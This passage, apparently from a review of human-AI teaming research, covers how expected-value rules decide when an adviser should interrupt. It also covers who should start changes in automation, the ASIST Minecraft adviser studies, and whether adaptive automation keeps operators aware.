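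| Who gets the text | Cost | Net value if the chance is 0.66 | Net value if the chance is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| The medic | 15 s | about +25 s | −3 s |
| All three | 45 s | about −5 s | −33 s |

If the chance that the medic doesn't know is 0.66, the adviser should text her and leave the others alone. If the chance is 0.2, the warning saves only 12 seconds on average and takes 15, so the adviser should text nobody. The break-even chance is 15/60, or 0.25. Because this is well below one half, the adviser should sometimes warn people who probably know already. For example, if somebody is calling for help from beside the rubble, the chance that the medic doesn't know falls to about 0.39, but the warning still saves 23 seconds on average, which is more than the 15 it takes.

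Horvitz's full rule also allows an unneeded interruption to cost more than a needed one. It compares four outcomes, since the system either acts or doesn't, and the person either wants the action or doesn't. Let *L* be what is lost by acting when nobody wants it, and *G* what is gained by acting when somebody does, each compared with doing nothing. The system should act when the probability that the person wants the action exceeds

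p* = L / (L + G)

In the medic's case, *L* is 15 seconds and *G* is 60 − 15 = 45 seconds, which again gives a threshold of 0.25. If a pointless text annoyed her so much that she lost 25 seconds instead of 15, the threshold would rise to 25/70, or about 0.36.

How much an interruption disrupts a person is uncertain, because it depends on what the person is doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) averages the disruption over the possible activities, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 0.75 chance that the medic is walking, when a text would delay her by 5 seconds, and a 0.25 chance that she is talking another rescuer through a treatment by radio, when it would delay her by 45. The expected delay is then 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 45 = 15 seconds.

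Waiting can reduce the disruption, but it also makes the message less useful. For email, Horvitz and colleagues compared telling people about a message now with letting them find it when they next checked. The medic will find out about the rubble when she reaches it, and each second of delay adds a second of walking in each direction. If any radio call will be over in five seconds, after which a text delays her by only 5 seconds, the adviser should wait. The warning will then save 50 seconds if she needs it, for a net value of 0.66 × 50 − 5, or 28 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for interrupting now. If the call might last ten seconds, waiting gives only 21 seconds, so the adviser should interrupt.

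Combining messages can also make an interruption worthwhile. Two updates worth 10 seconds each don't justify separate 15-second interruptions, but together they justify a single text that takes 18 seconds to read. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values may overestimate the benefit, because messages that arrive close together often contain overlapping information.

Weighing the benefit of an interruption against the disruption it causes is easier than estimating either. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2005 system that predicted with 78% accuracy whether people could be interrupted, judged against their own reports. A simpler approach is to wait for a natural break between activities. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Mullins, Fouse and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier research made interruptions less disruptive by timing notifications this way. Benefits are even harder to estimate,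 because seconds are a poor measure when a delay could kill a patient. A designer who sets the threshold for interrupting is deciding, explicitly or not, how many unnecessary interruptions are acceptable to prevent one death.

Judging each message separately also ignores the cumulative effect of messages over a mission. A medic who has received ten unnecessary texts may not read the eleventh. The designer can account for this by setting a larger penalty for unneeded messages, as in the 25-second example, but would need data from real crews to know how large it should be.

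### Asking before acting

Software can also ask what the person wants. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar with the details filled in. Suppose that opening it saves a user who wants it 10 seconds and costs one who doesn't 10 seconds. Asking first saves 8 seconds if the answer is yes and wastes 2 if it is no. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the expected values are

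- opening it: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- asking: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2
- doing nothing: 0

The program's best option is to do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and open the calendar when *p* is above 0.8. LookOut let users set either the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds. If it asked a question and got no reply, it withdrew. It also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read them. In a 2026 university lecture on interaction design, Mutlu still teaches the same three options as "act, ask, or wait".

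Asking is less useful when the system can only pass on information. Texting the medic to ask whether she knows about the rubble interrupts her as much as a warning would, and tells her about the rubble anyway. Asking makes more sense when the system would otherwise take an action that is tedious or dangerous to reverse, such as sending the transporter to another entrance.

### Who should start the change?

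In adaptive automation the machine changes its own level or share of the work, and in adaptable automation the human makes that change. The case for adaptive automation is that people who need help are often too busy to ask for it. William Rouse, quoted by Prinzel, argued in 1988 that the machine will probably have to start the change because the human needs help as a result of excess workload. Feigh and colleagues cite older experiments that support this. One found that people stop planning ahead when they are very busy, and another found that the time people spent working out the best order for their tasks cancelled out the gains from following it.

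Automation that needs instructions can also save effort in quiet periods but add work in busy ones, a problem researchers call clumsy automation. Prinzel gives the example of a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight computer during the descent, when he should be looking out for other aircraft.

Supporters of adaptable automation reply that people who change the settings themselves at least know about the change. When the machine makes the change, the operator has to notice it, understand it and adjust, possibly while doing something else. Charles Billings and David Woods raised another concern in 1994, warning that self-adapting automation, as it then stood, was a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. Woods later described a double bind in which one party is responsible for the outcome while another controls how the work is done.

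Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that operators should delegate to automation much as they would to a junior colleague, deciding which tasks to hand over, how the machine should do them and how closely to check the results. This keeps the operator in charge, but it takes time and attention that the operator may not have. Having a choice also does not always improve decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information a system gave about its reasoning used its advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

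Much of the disagreement comes from considering different situations. Delegation suits a crew that has a few minutes to plan, while a machine-initiated change suits an emergency that leaves no time for discussion. Feigh and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system meant to take over flying when another aircraft is too close for a human to react in time. The 1985 electronic warfare design similarly allowed emergency changes without the operator's consent but required approval for others. A crew could also delegate in advance, for example by agreeing before it enters the building that the adviser may redirect the transporter if nobody replies within ten seconds.

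Other compromises let the machine propose a change and the human decide. CODA has three modes. In the first, it monitors the situation and informs the controller. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In the third, it starts the action, notifies the controller and allows a veto. CODA handles only supporting tasks, and the controller alone is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues developed these rules in workshops with expert controllers, but their paper reports no test of whether the rules improve performance.

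Approval and veto have different effects when the operator is too busy to reply. If the system needs approval, the operator gets no help, which is the problem adaptive automation was supposed to solve. If the system only allows a veto, it goes ahead, although the operator may not have seen the notice. A designer therefore has to decide, for each action, whether it would be worse to withhold help or to act without the operator's knowledge. For example, the system could reasonably redirect the transporter to a longer but safe route without a reply, but it should wait for approval before sending him into a corridor that nobody has checked.

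Some evidence supports asking permission before a handoff. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed computer-based, flying-related tasks while a workload model controlled the automation. The aviators understood the situation better, and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated, when handoffs were voluntary than when the system forced them. Because the workload model ran in every session, the result supports asking for consent within an adaptive system but does not show how the aviators would have done with full control of the automation.

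## Do AI advisers and AI team members improve coordination?

A well-timed text may not help if the medic ignores it or the crew has already solved the problem by radio. To test whether advice improves a team's work, researchers have to compare teams that get it with teams that don't. The main experiments have used games, web-based tasks and simulators. DARPA's ASIST programme, which used Minecraft, produced the largest public collection of data on human-AI teams, according to ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

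### Six advisers in a Minecraft rescue

The programme's third study closely resembled the rescue in the collapsed building. A medic, an engineer and a transporter searched for victims while an adviser watched and sent text messages to one, two or all three of them. Six research groups each built an AI adviser. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind in artificial social intelligence* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes 113 teams: 14 with each AI adviser, 14 with a human adviser and 15 with none. Every team carried out two 17-minute missions.

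The rules of the game forced the players to coordinate. The medic could stabilise a critically injured victim only if another player stood close by. Only the medic could identify a victim's type of injury, which determined where the victim had to go. Only the engineer knew which rooms were likely to collapse, and only the engineer could clear a way out for anyone trapped in one. The advisers could see what each player saw and did, but they had no list of where the victims or the dangerous rooms were. Because DARPA wanted AI that supports teamwork, the advisers could not do any rescue work themselves.

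The published comparisons of these conditions are partial, and none shows a general improvement in scores. Pynadath and colleagues, who built one of the six advisers, report that even teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with none. The 13 teams that worked with the group's own AI adviser had the lowest mission scores. The group points out that these teams had generally done worse on earlier tests of game skill, and that its adviser sent the fewest messages and had no model of the task. However, these teams had the best score for collective effort, ahead of even the teams with a human adviser.

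With 14 or 15 teams in each condition, the study could easily miss a real effect. A comparison of two groups this small will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about as large as the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from team to team. The study could not show whether an adviser raised scores by a few per cent.

Bendell and colleagues pooled the six AI advisers to get a larger group, and also asked whether advice helped some teams more than others. They rated each team's potential for the task and for teamwork, using tests of gaming skill, sense of direction and social ability that the players took before the missions. They compared the 53 teams that were high on both or low on both. The type of adviser had no overall effect on scores in the second mission, but its effect depended on the team's potential. AI advisers helped low-potential teams about as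 much as the human adviser did, and may have lowered the scores of high-potential teams.

Advice also seemed to improve one aspect of coordination. Teams without an adviser lost more time to players getting trapped in collapsing rooms, which happens mainly when a player enters without knowing what the engineer knows. That is a failure of team SA by Endsley's definition. Teams with an adviser did not score higher overall, which is unsurprising given the weak link between SA and performance.

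Some of the groups behind these findings probably contained just a handful of teams, because only 29 of the 113 teams had a human adviser or no adviser, and fewer than half of all teams had one of the two extreme profiles. The players were strangers to one another, with an average age of about 23. If the results hold up, an experienced rescue crew would have more in common with the high-potential teams, which gained least.

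Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, analysed transcripts of 222 missions from the same study. Their software groups missions into eight clusters by the words players used and ranks the clusters by average score, from 635 points down to 421. Teams without an adviser did best, with 16 of their 28 missions in the top three clusters and 5 in the bottom three, compared with 9 and 13 for the adviser that Pynadath and colleagues built. The researchers, who include Pynadath, conclude that the no-adviser condition happened to get better teams and that the advisers did not cause the difference.

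They may be right, but their analysis cannot show it, because they judged each team's quality from its conversation during the missions, after the advisers had started sending messages. They also found that teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between clusters differently from teams with none, which suggests that the advisers changed how people talked. If advice made a good team talk like a mediocre one, this method would classify it as a team that was mediocre by chance. Tests taken before the missions are a fairer measure of quality, and they support the explanation for one adviser, whose players had lower game skills from the start.

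Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on the programme with Arizona State University, told ASU News that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

### Which messages helped?

Some of the advice was bad, so an average across all messages could hide the good advice. One adviser sent the same team "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 copies of "Great job adapting your behavior!" This was far from typical. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions, or about nine per mission.

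Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, classified the messages by content. For each team's second mission, they compared the share of messages of each type with the score.

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | A nearby victim is ready to be moved | 3.2% | 0.32 |
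| Status update | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

The correlation for information accounts for about 10% of the differences in score, and the other two for about 6% each. Teams that got a larger share of information also rescued more of the critically injured victims, who needed two players at once (r = 0.31), while teams that got a larger share of encouragement rescued fewer (r = −0.26). The information may have helped players coordinate, and the encouragement may have distracted them.

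However, the correlations do not show that the messages caused the results, because the advisers were reacting to what teams did. For example, an adviser could send the message that five stabilised victims needed transport only to a team that had already stabilised five victims, so the team's success may explain the message. For one adviser, teams that got a larger share of messages about using markers placed fewer markers (r = −0.60). The reminders may have backfired, or the adviser may have had more reason to remind teams that kept forgetting their markers.

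Differences between the advisers could also produce these correlations, since some sent a great deal of encouragement and others sent none. If an adviser that sent a lot of encouragement also timed its messages badly, or happened to get weak teams, encouragement would look harmful even if it had no effect. Bendell and colleagues therefore examined each adviser separately. A larger share of encouragement was correlated with lower scores for one adviser (r = −0.56) and with fewer rescues of critically injured victims for another (r = −0.61). These results make it less likely that differences between advisers explain everything, but they rest on only about 14 teams per adviser. The researchers also tested many combinations of messages and outcomes, and they warn that some of their findings may be false positives.

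Shares also have to add up to 100%. If encouragement makes up more of what a team receives, other messages must make up less, and the harm might come from the missing information. This is a particular problem for the adviser that Pynadath and colleagues built, because it could send each kind of message only once per mission, so a large share of encouragement mostly means that it sent little else.

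Pynadath and colleagues compared behaviour before and after each message and found a more favourable result for encouragement. In every mission where their adviser congratulated a player for bringing a victim to the treatment area, the team completed activities more often afterwards. Telling a team that one player was ignoring requests also seemed to help, since ignored requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. A more general suggestion to help a player who had several unanswered requests was followed by an improvement in only 2 of 20 missions.

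With this method, improvements that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the adviser's messages. The adviser sent messages about ignored requests when there were already many of them, and an unusually bad spell tends to be followed by a better one with or without a message. Teams may also complete more activities later in a mission because they have found more victims by then. In a better test, the adviser would decide when to send a message, then randomly withhold it half the time. Any average difference between the occasions with and without a message would then be due to the message.

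Messages about what people were thinking are especially relevant to context-driven support, because inferring beliefs was one of the programme's main aims. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that about 14% of messages included an explicit guess about a player's thoughts or intentions, such as "it seems you need some help". Teams that got more of these messages had lower scores (r = −0.29), but the link almost disappeared when the researchers used the proportion of messages that included such guesses instead of the number (r = −0.08). The researchers suggest that players already understood each other and found the remarks redundant.

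An adviser can still use its guesses about what team members know or believe without stating those guesses. If it estimates that the medic probably doesn't know about the rubble, it has good reason to text her, but the text should describe the rubble without mentioning what she seems to believe.

### How players saw their advisers

In the programme's fourth study, teams of three disposed of bombs in Minecraft. A bomb could require up to three coloured tools in a set order, and each player could carry only two colours. Using the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a player without the next colour needed a teammate close by. Teams could also return to a shop, where the clock stopped while they planned and bought tools.

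*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 missions played by 276 people, out of the 1,160 missions the study produced. Each team worked with one of two AI advisers, whose messages appeared on the players' screens with a choice of prepared replies. After a mission, the players rated their team and their adviser.

Teams that scored higher thought better of their own teamwork, but their ratings of the adviser did not differ notably from those of lower-scoring teams. Players may have seen the adviser as separate from the team and so given it no credit or blame for the result, or they may have seen it as part of the team but judged it by other standards. A developer could not have used these ratings to tell which teams had done well, and self-ratings of SA have a similar weakness.

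The article reports no clear performance gain over what might be expected of human-only teams. The advisers did seem to help the high-potential teams, particularly with suggestions about dividing up work and tools, whereas in the rescue study the low-potential teams benefited. The two studies used different tasks and advisers, so both results could be correct, but neither is yet a strong enough basis for choosing which crews get an adviser.

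The number of missions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One person took part in 131 of them, and repeated missions by the same people add less information than missions by new people. Most players were young men, and the average age was 20. Teams on their second to tenth mission together scored lower than teams on their first, so experience did not have a simple effect.

The advisers had no memory of previous missions, so veterans could get the same basic advice as beginners. The pop-up messages may also have been intrusive or hard to follow during a bomb disposal.

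### A coach that detects conflicting plans

AI coaching has produced a clearer benefit in a much simpler setting. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built a coach that looks for team members whose plans don't fit together. Each team in their experiments paired one person with one simulated robot, and they worked together through a web page.

In a task called Movers, the person and the robot carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They have to lift each box together, but they can see only part of the room and cannot talk, so they may wait beside different boxes. Their score is 150 minus the number of time steps they take. In the other task, Flood, a police car and a fire engine have 30 steps to rescue seven victims. Either vehicle can rescue three of the victims alone, but they must repair a bridge together before they can reach the other four.

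Socratic learns how people behave from recorded examples. Forty people did each task four times and marked where they intended to go, such as to box 2. From these records, the software learns how likely a person with a given intention is to take each action in a given situation, and how likely they are to switch to another intention afterwards. Marking intentions takes a lot of work, so Seo and colleagues tested whether the software could learn from only 30% of the marks.

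During a mission, the software sees each move but not the intention behind it. It works backwards from the moves using Bayes' rule, much as the rescue adviser did when the medic walked towards the blocked passage. A person who passes box 1 and turns towards box 2 probably wants box 2. Socratic then predicts the score if both team members carry on with their current intentions, and the score if they had the best possible combination of intentions. It interrupts when

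score with the best plan − score with current intentions > cost of interrupting + margin

This is the expected-value rule for interruptions with a safety margin added. In Movers, the cost is one step and the margin is five, so the predicted gain must exceed 6. Suppose the person is heading for box 1 and the robot for box 2, and the software predicts 80 points if they carry on and 90 if they go to box 2 together (both predictions are invented). The gain is 10, so the software pauses the game and recommends box 2. If the gain were only 4 points, it would not interrupt, even though it had detected the conflict. Seo and colleagues set the cost to zero in Flood because they considered a short delay acceptable if it might save lives.

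Researchers tested the AI coach, Socratic, on 60 new people, half of whom received coaching. In Movers, coached teams averaged 90.8 points after subtracting a penalty for interruptions, and uncoached teams averaged 78.6. The coached teams' scores also varied much less (standard deviation 8.4 versus 21.7), so the coach may have helped mostly by preventing very bad missions. In Flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 victims and uncoached teams 5.3. Socratic interrupted an average of 3.9 times in Movers and 2.3 times in Flood.

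It is less clear how often the software correctly recognised an intention. Seo and colleagues tested the reverse, giving the learned model an intention and checking in simulation whether it completed that part of the task within 20 steps. It succeeded 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood. These figures measure how well the model imitates a person whose intention is known, not how well it recognises an unknown one. The model almost always succeeded at taking a box to the truck, but it rescued the victims at the campsite only 38% of the time. In most failures, it did not finish anything in time.

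The coach had a large advantage because it could see the whole map, while the person saw only part of it and could not ask the robot where it was going. A radio or a bigger map might have prevented many of these mistakes. The uncoached group had neither, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from inferring intentions and how much came from getting more information. The robot was also easier to model than a person, because the researchers had designed its behaviour. In the collapsed building, the adviser would have an incomplete map and three human teammates who already talk to each other.

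Participants also rated the coach lower in Flood, the harder task, than in Movers, with averages of 3.3 and 3.8 out of 5. In Flood, more participants disagreed than agreed that its suggestions were timely. One participant wasted several moves because a suggestion came too late.

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, by Mullins and Fiore, tested a decision aid in more realistic missions. Twenty-eight military personnel completed ten missions in a simulated combat environment, alternating between missions with and without the aid. The aid indicated when to switch tasks and allowed them to divide the work flexibly. Cognitive efficiency, a measure of the balance between performance and workload, was higher with the aid. This is encouraging for context-driven support, but the measure can improve because people find the work easier,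 even if they do it no better.

### What language models could add

The ASIST advisers and Socratic could not hold a conversation. Players in the bomb-disposal study could only choose from prepared replies because the designers did not trust software to understand free text reliably in real time. Current language models can understand free text, so an adviser built on one could ask the engineer what he meant by "the bad beam" or answer the medic's question about another way out. The ASIST advisers' poor results therefore don't show how well a language model would do in their place.

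A language model would still have to recognise when a team needs help, and one small test of this went badly. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, to describe their eight clusters of rescue missions. With no information about scores, it gave every cluster a favourable label. When asked for labels that reflected performance, it called the worst cluster "Good Communication". It produced more suitable labels only after they told it how the clusters ranked, and even then it named one "Rank-4 Team". The researchers acknowledge that stronger models or other methods might do better. Models have improved greatly since Llama 3.3, but a developer should still check that an adviser can recognise when a team is struggling before letting it interrupt.

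The researchers' own word-counting method was more useful for this purpose. Given the first 10% of a transcript, it correctly predicted the whole mission's cluster 47% of the time, compared with 16% for always choosing the most common cluster. Given half the transcript, it was right 90% of the time. Part of this success is automatic, because the whole transcript includes the part already read. The clusters explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Such a prediction could give an adviser a reason to look more closely at a team, but it would not indicate what advice to give.

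### Machines that do part of the work

A machine can also take one of a crew's jobs instead of advising the crew. Before ASIST, researchers at Arizona State University tested a synthetic pilot in a drone simulator. The pilot, a navigator and a photographer had to exchange text messages to get usable photographs of their targets. Crews with the synthetic pilot performed about as well as crews with a novice human pilot, but the software sent less information unprompted and was poor at predicting what its teammates would need to know.

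Researchers can easily miss that weakness if they look only at the overall score, because the other team members can ask for what they need when a mission goes to plan. But people ask only about what they know might have changed. If the transporter in the collapsed building mentioned blocked passages only when asked, the medic would have no reason to ask until she reached the rubble.

A later experiment produced a more impressive score but a less comfortable team. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used an online simulation in which three players manage a city's hazardous-materials, police and fire services. A collision involving a tanker, for example, requires a police car, a fire engine and a chemical truck. Each player controls only some of the vehicles, and events expire if help arrives too late. Sixty people recruited online formed ten teams of three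 people, ten of two people and one AI player, and ten of one person and two AI players. Another ten teams consisted entirely of AI players.

The mixed human-AI teams outscored the all-human teams on both the task and the study's measure of team situation awareness. The teams with no people did best. But perceived team cognition, the members' sense that they shared an understanding of the work, was 58% lower in the mixed teams than in the all-human teams. It also did not predict how well teams performed.

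The scores do not show that adding an AI player improves coordination, because the AI players may have been better at sending vehicles to the right places. If so, replacing a person with an AI player would raise the score even if the team coordinated less well. The success of the all-AI teams supports this explanation. To test coordination separately, the researchers would need human and AI players of equal individual skill.

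Perceived team cognition may have dropped because the AI players could not use the chat. In a team with two of them, the one human had nobody to talk to. A silent player could still be useful because the simulation showed everyone the active events and their status. In the collapsed building, only the engineer has seen the crack in the beam, so his silence would be much more dangerous. Results from one task may therefore not carry over to another, even when both have three specialised roles and a time limit.

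### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers want to build machines that people treat as teammates, while others think it is misleading to call a machine a teammate. In this dispute, "teammate" means more than doing the interdependent work that defines a human-machine team.

Supporters of the term start from what a team needs. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* says ASIST aims to build partners that people can rely on like any other good teammate, and argues that such partners must take part in social exchanges as well as carry out tasks. Thinking of the synthetic pilot as a crew member draws a designer's attention to the information it does not provide unprompted, whereas a designer who thinks of it as a flying tool might be satisfied once it flies well. McNeese and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, count autonomous agents as full team members but exclude automation.

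One reason to call the AI a tool is that people who hear "teammate" may expect it to notice when they are in trouble, speak up without being asked and remember yesterday's mission. The synthetic pilot was weak at volunteering information, and the bomb-disposal advisers had no memory of earlier missions. Even Jamie Gorman, who wants AI teammates and directs Arizona State University's centre for human, AI and robot teaming, told ASU News that getting AI close to human thinking would require "a major leap forward".

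The other objection is that software cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, as a human engineer can for forgetting to report a cracked beam. If the crew speaks of the adviser as a colleague, it may become less clear that a person has to check the map and decide whether to enter the corridor. The crew could then unintentionally end up in Woods's double bind.

The experiments do not settle whether AI advisers can be teammates. Players in the bomb-disposal study did not rate their adviser according to the team's success, which suggests that they didn't see it as a full member. But this could be because the advisers contributed little, and players might have given a more useful one some of the credit. Bendell and colleagues take the positive correlations for some messages in the rescue study as evidence that even early AI advisers can be teammates. This conclusion is too strong, because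 such correlations do not establish that the messages helped, and a good alarm can also improve a team's score without being a teammate.

Much of the disagreement disappears if designers separate the machine's part in coordination from its responsibility for the outcome. It makes sense to include the adviser when the crew works out who needs to hear about the beam, because the adviser has information that others need and needs information from them. But a named person should decide whether the corridor is safe, and the adviser should count as equipment in that decision.

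## Does automation that adapts to workload keep operators aware?

Suppose the rescue crew gets three search drones, and the transporter has to check their video for casualties between trips to the ambulances. If software always checked the video, he would have less to do, but he would probably stop looking and know less about the rooms the drones had searched. If he always checked it himself, he would miss casualties whenever the radio got busy. Adaptive automation would take over checking the video only when he was overloaded and hand the task back afterwards. The hypothesis is that this lowers workload without the loss of awareness that comes with a fixed, high level of automation.

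*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes the unexpected harms of automation largely to designers who fix its type and level in advance. A fixed setting may not suit an operator for a whole shift, because people's needs change as they work. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes professional train drivers who completed two simulated eight-hour shifts and failed to act far more often when extremely tired.

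To support the hypothesis, an experiment has to show that people with adaptive help know more about what is going on than people with fixed help, and that their workload is lower than with no help. They should also do better than people who get the same amount of help at random times, since even badly timed help gives some relief.

### Supervising simulated drones and ground vehicles

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) reports one of the most direct tests. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions on a computer. In each, they identified 20 targets from a drone's video, dealt with seven stops by a ground vehicle, acknowledged their own call sign on the radio and answered yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain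 sector.

Participants also had to watch a map of the targets they had identified. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped two squares, and they had to press the space bar if they noticed. This tests level 1 SA. In a preliminary experiment with 16 other people and no automation, participants noticed 35% of the jumps that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, but only 13% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

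The aid was software that identified the drone's targets. Some missions had no aid. In others, it always came on halfway through, after four icon jumps. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the four jumps. Once on, it stayed on until the end. The table gives the results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for each mission as a whole.

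| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Performance-triggered aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| SA questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid were better than none on all three measures. The triggered aid was also better than the fixed aid on icon jumps and workload, but the difference on the situation awareness questions was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that two questions per half-mission may have been too few to detect a difference.

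Participants without the aid scored 29.7%, below the about 50% expected from guessing every answer, which suggests that they left many questions unanswered. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more time to answer rather than from knowing more.

The triggered aid's advantage over the fixed aid is hard to attribute to adaptation, because the two aids worked almost identically in practice. Participants did badly enough to trigger the aid in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and in those missions it came on at the same moment as the fixed aid. Yet they noticed about 15 percentage points more jumps than with the fixed aid. The four missions without the aid cannot explain this, because even noticing every jump in them would have raised the average by less than four points. The researchers also got the same statistical results when they left out the participants who had not triggered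 the aid. Something other than better timing must have caused the difference, possibly chance.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive help evens out performance across participants. Under low load, three participants did well enough at first not to trigger the aid, and the other 13 caught up with them in the second half. But the researchers split the participants by their performance on only four jumps each. Some of the three had probably been lucky and some of the 13 unlucky, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat without any aid.

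The experiment is good evidence that an aid can free people to notice other things. The researchers tested participants' awareness of the map, which the aid gave them more time to watch. But because the aid never failed, the experiment did not test whether participants would have caught a target the software had misidentified. A transporter with similar software might follow the radio better and still not realise that the software had mistaken a casualty for a pile of coats.

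### Separating the timing from the amount of help

In 2004, David Kaber and Mica Endsley varied how much of a simulated control task the computer did and how long each automated period lasted. Situation awareness (SA) depended mainly on how much the computer did, and was higher at intermediate levels. The length of the automated periods mainly affected workload and performance on a secondary gauge-monitoring task. Parasuraman and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that adaptive automation improves SA. But the handovers followed a schedule rather than the person's workload, and the benefit for SA came from the level of automation.

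In a 2007 experiment with simulated drones, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used a neural network to estimate workload from physiological signals and turned on an aid when workload was high. As a control, they also turned the aid on at random times. Performance improved more when the aid followed workload, and it improved most when they tailored the task's difficulty to each person. This is stronger evidence for well-timed help than the 2009 experiment, but it concerns performance, which can improve without people understanding the situation any better.

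Newer work has similar gaps. *Adaptive ground control system of muliple-UAV operators in a simulated environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) tested an adaptive control station for people who operate several drones. Pupil size and gaze suggested lower workload, and participants liked the station. This supports the claim that adaptive automation lowers workload, but not that it keeps operators aware. Vogl and colleagues did measure awareness in their experiment with Army aviators, but they compared voluntary handoffs with forced ones, not adaptive automation with fixed automation.

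In 2022, the National Academies committee still listed it as an open research question whether an AI system performs better if it is aware of the operator's state. The committee also asked how such a system should help people understand the changes it makes.

### Does more automation reduce awareness?

The case for adaptive automation also assumes that fixed, high automation harms awareness. In the expected pattern, which researchers call the lumberjack effect, more automation helps while it works but makes things worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case for the effect mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Onnasch and Wickens published with two colleagues.

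The meta-analysis ranked systems by degree of automation. Software for the drones might highlight a shape in the video, identify it as a casualty, recommend sending the medic, or dispatch a robot with a stretcher. Each later stage counts as more automation, and so does giving people less say at any stage.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers also ranked the results and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. They counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsens with every increase. If performance is best at the highest of three levels and tied at the other two, tau is about 0.82.

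| Outcome | Studies | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| SA | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit for routine performance is the clearest result, and the evidence on SA is much weaker. SA fell with more automation in five studies, showed no effect in four and rose in two, including Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment. The average decline was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049) and would not have been significant in a two-sided test. The researchers also counted some operator errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost SA. Because these errors are also a measure of performance, it is harder to tell whether lower awareness caused worse performance.

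The effect on workload was inconsistent too. Workload fell in six studies, rose in two and did not change in four. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes mixed findings from earlier studies of partly automated cars. Some found poor levels of workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

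Awareness may depend on what operators do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, reports that drivers' SA deteriorates under automation when they do things unrelated to driving. Participants in the 2009 drone experiment had little opportunity to do unrelated things, because the researchers gave them a map to watch and questions to answer.

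The trade-off was stronger in six studies that compared software that only analyses information with software that also recommends or chooses an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Having to choose an action themselves may force people to understand the situation, so software that identifies a casualty may be safer than software that also decides whom to send. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the overall results, and not all six studies tested a breakdown.

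Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, but a designer needs to know its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation saves the crew 2 minutes per search when it works and loses them 20 minutes when it fails. It saves time on average if it fails in fewer than 1 in 11 searches. If a failure loses them 60 minutes, the limit is 1 in 31. A designer cannot tell from the meta-analysis which of these figures is closer to the truth, and most of its data came from students.

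### The challenge from nuclear plant simulators

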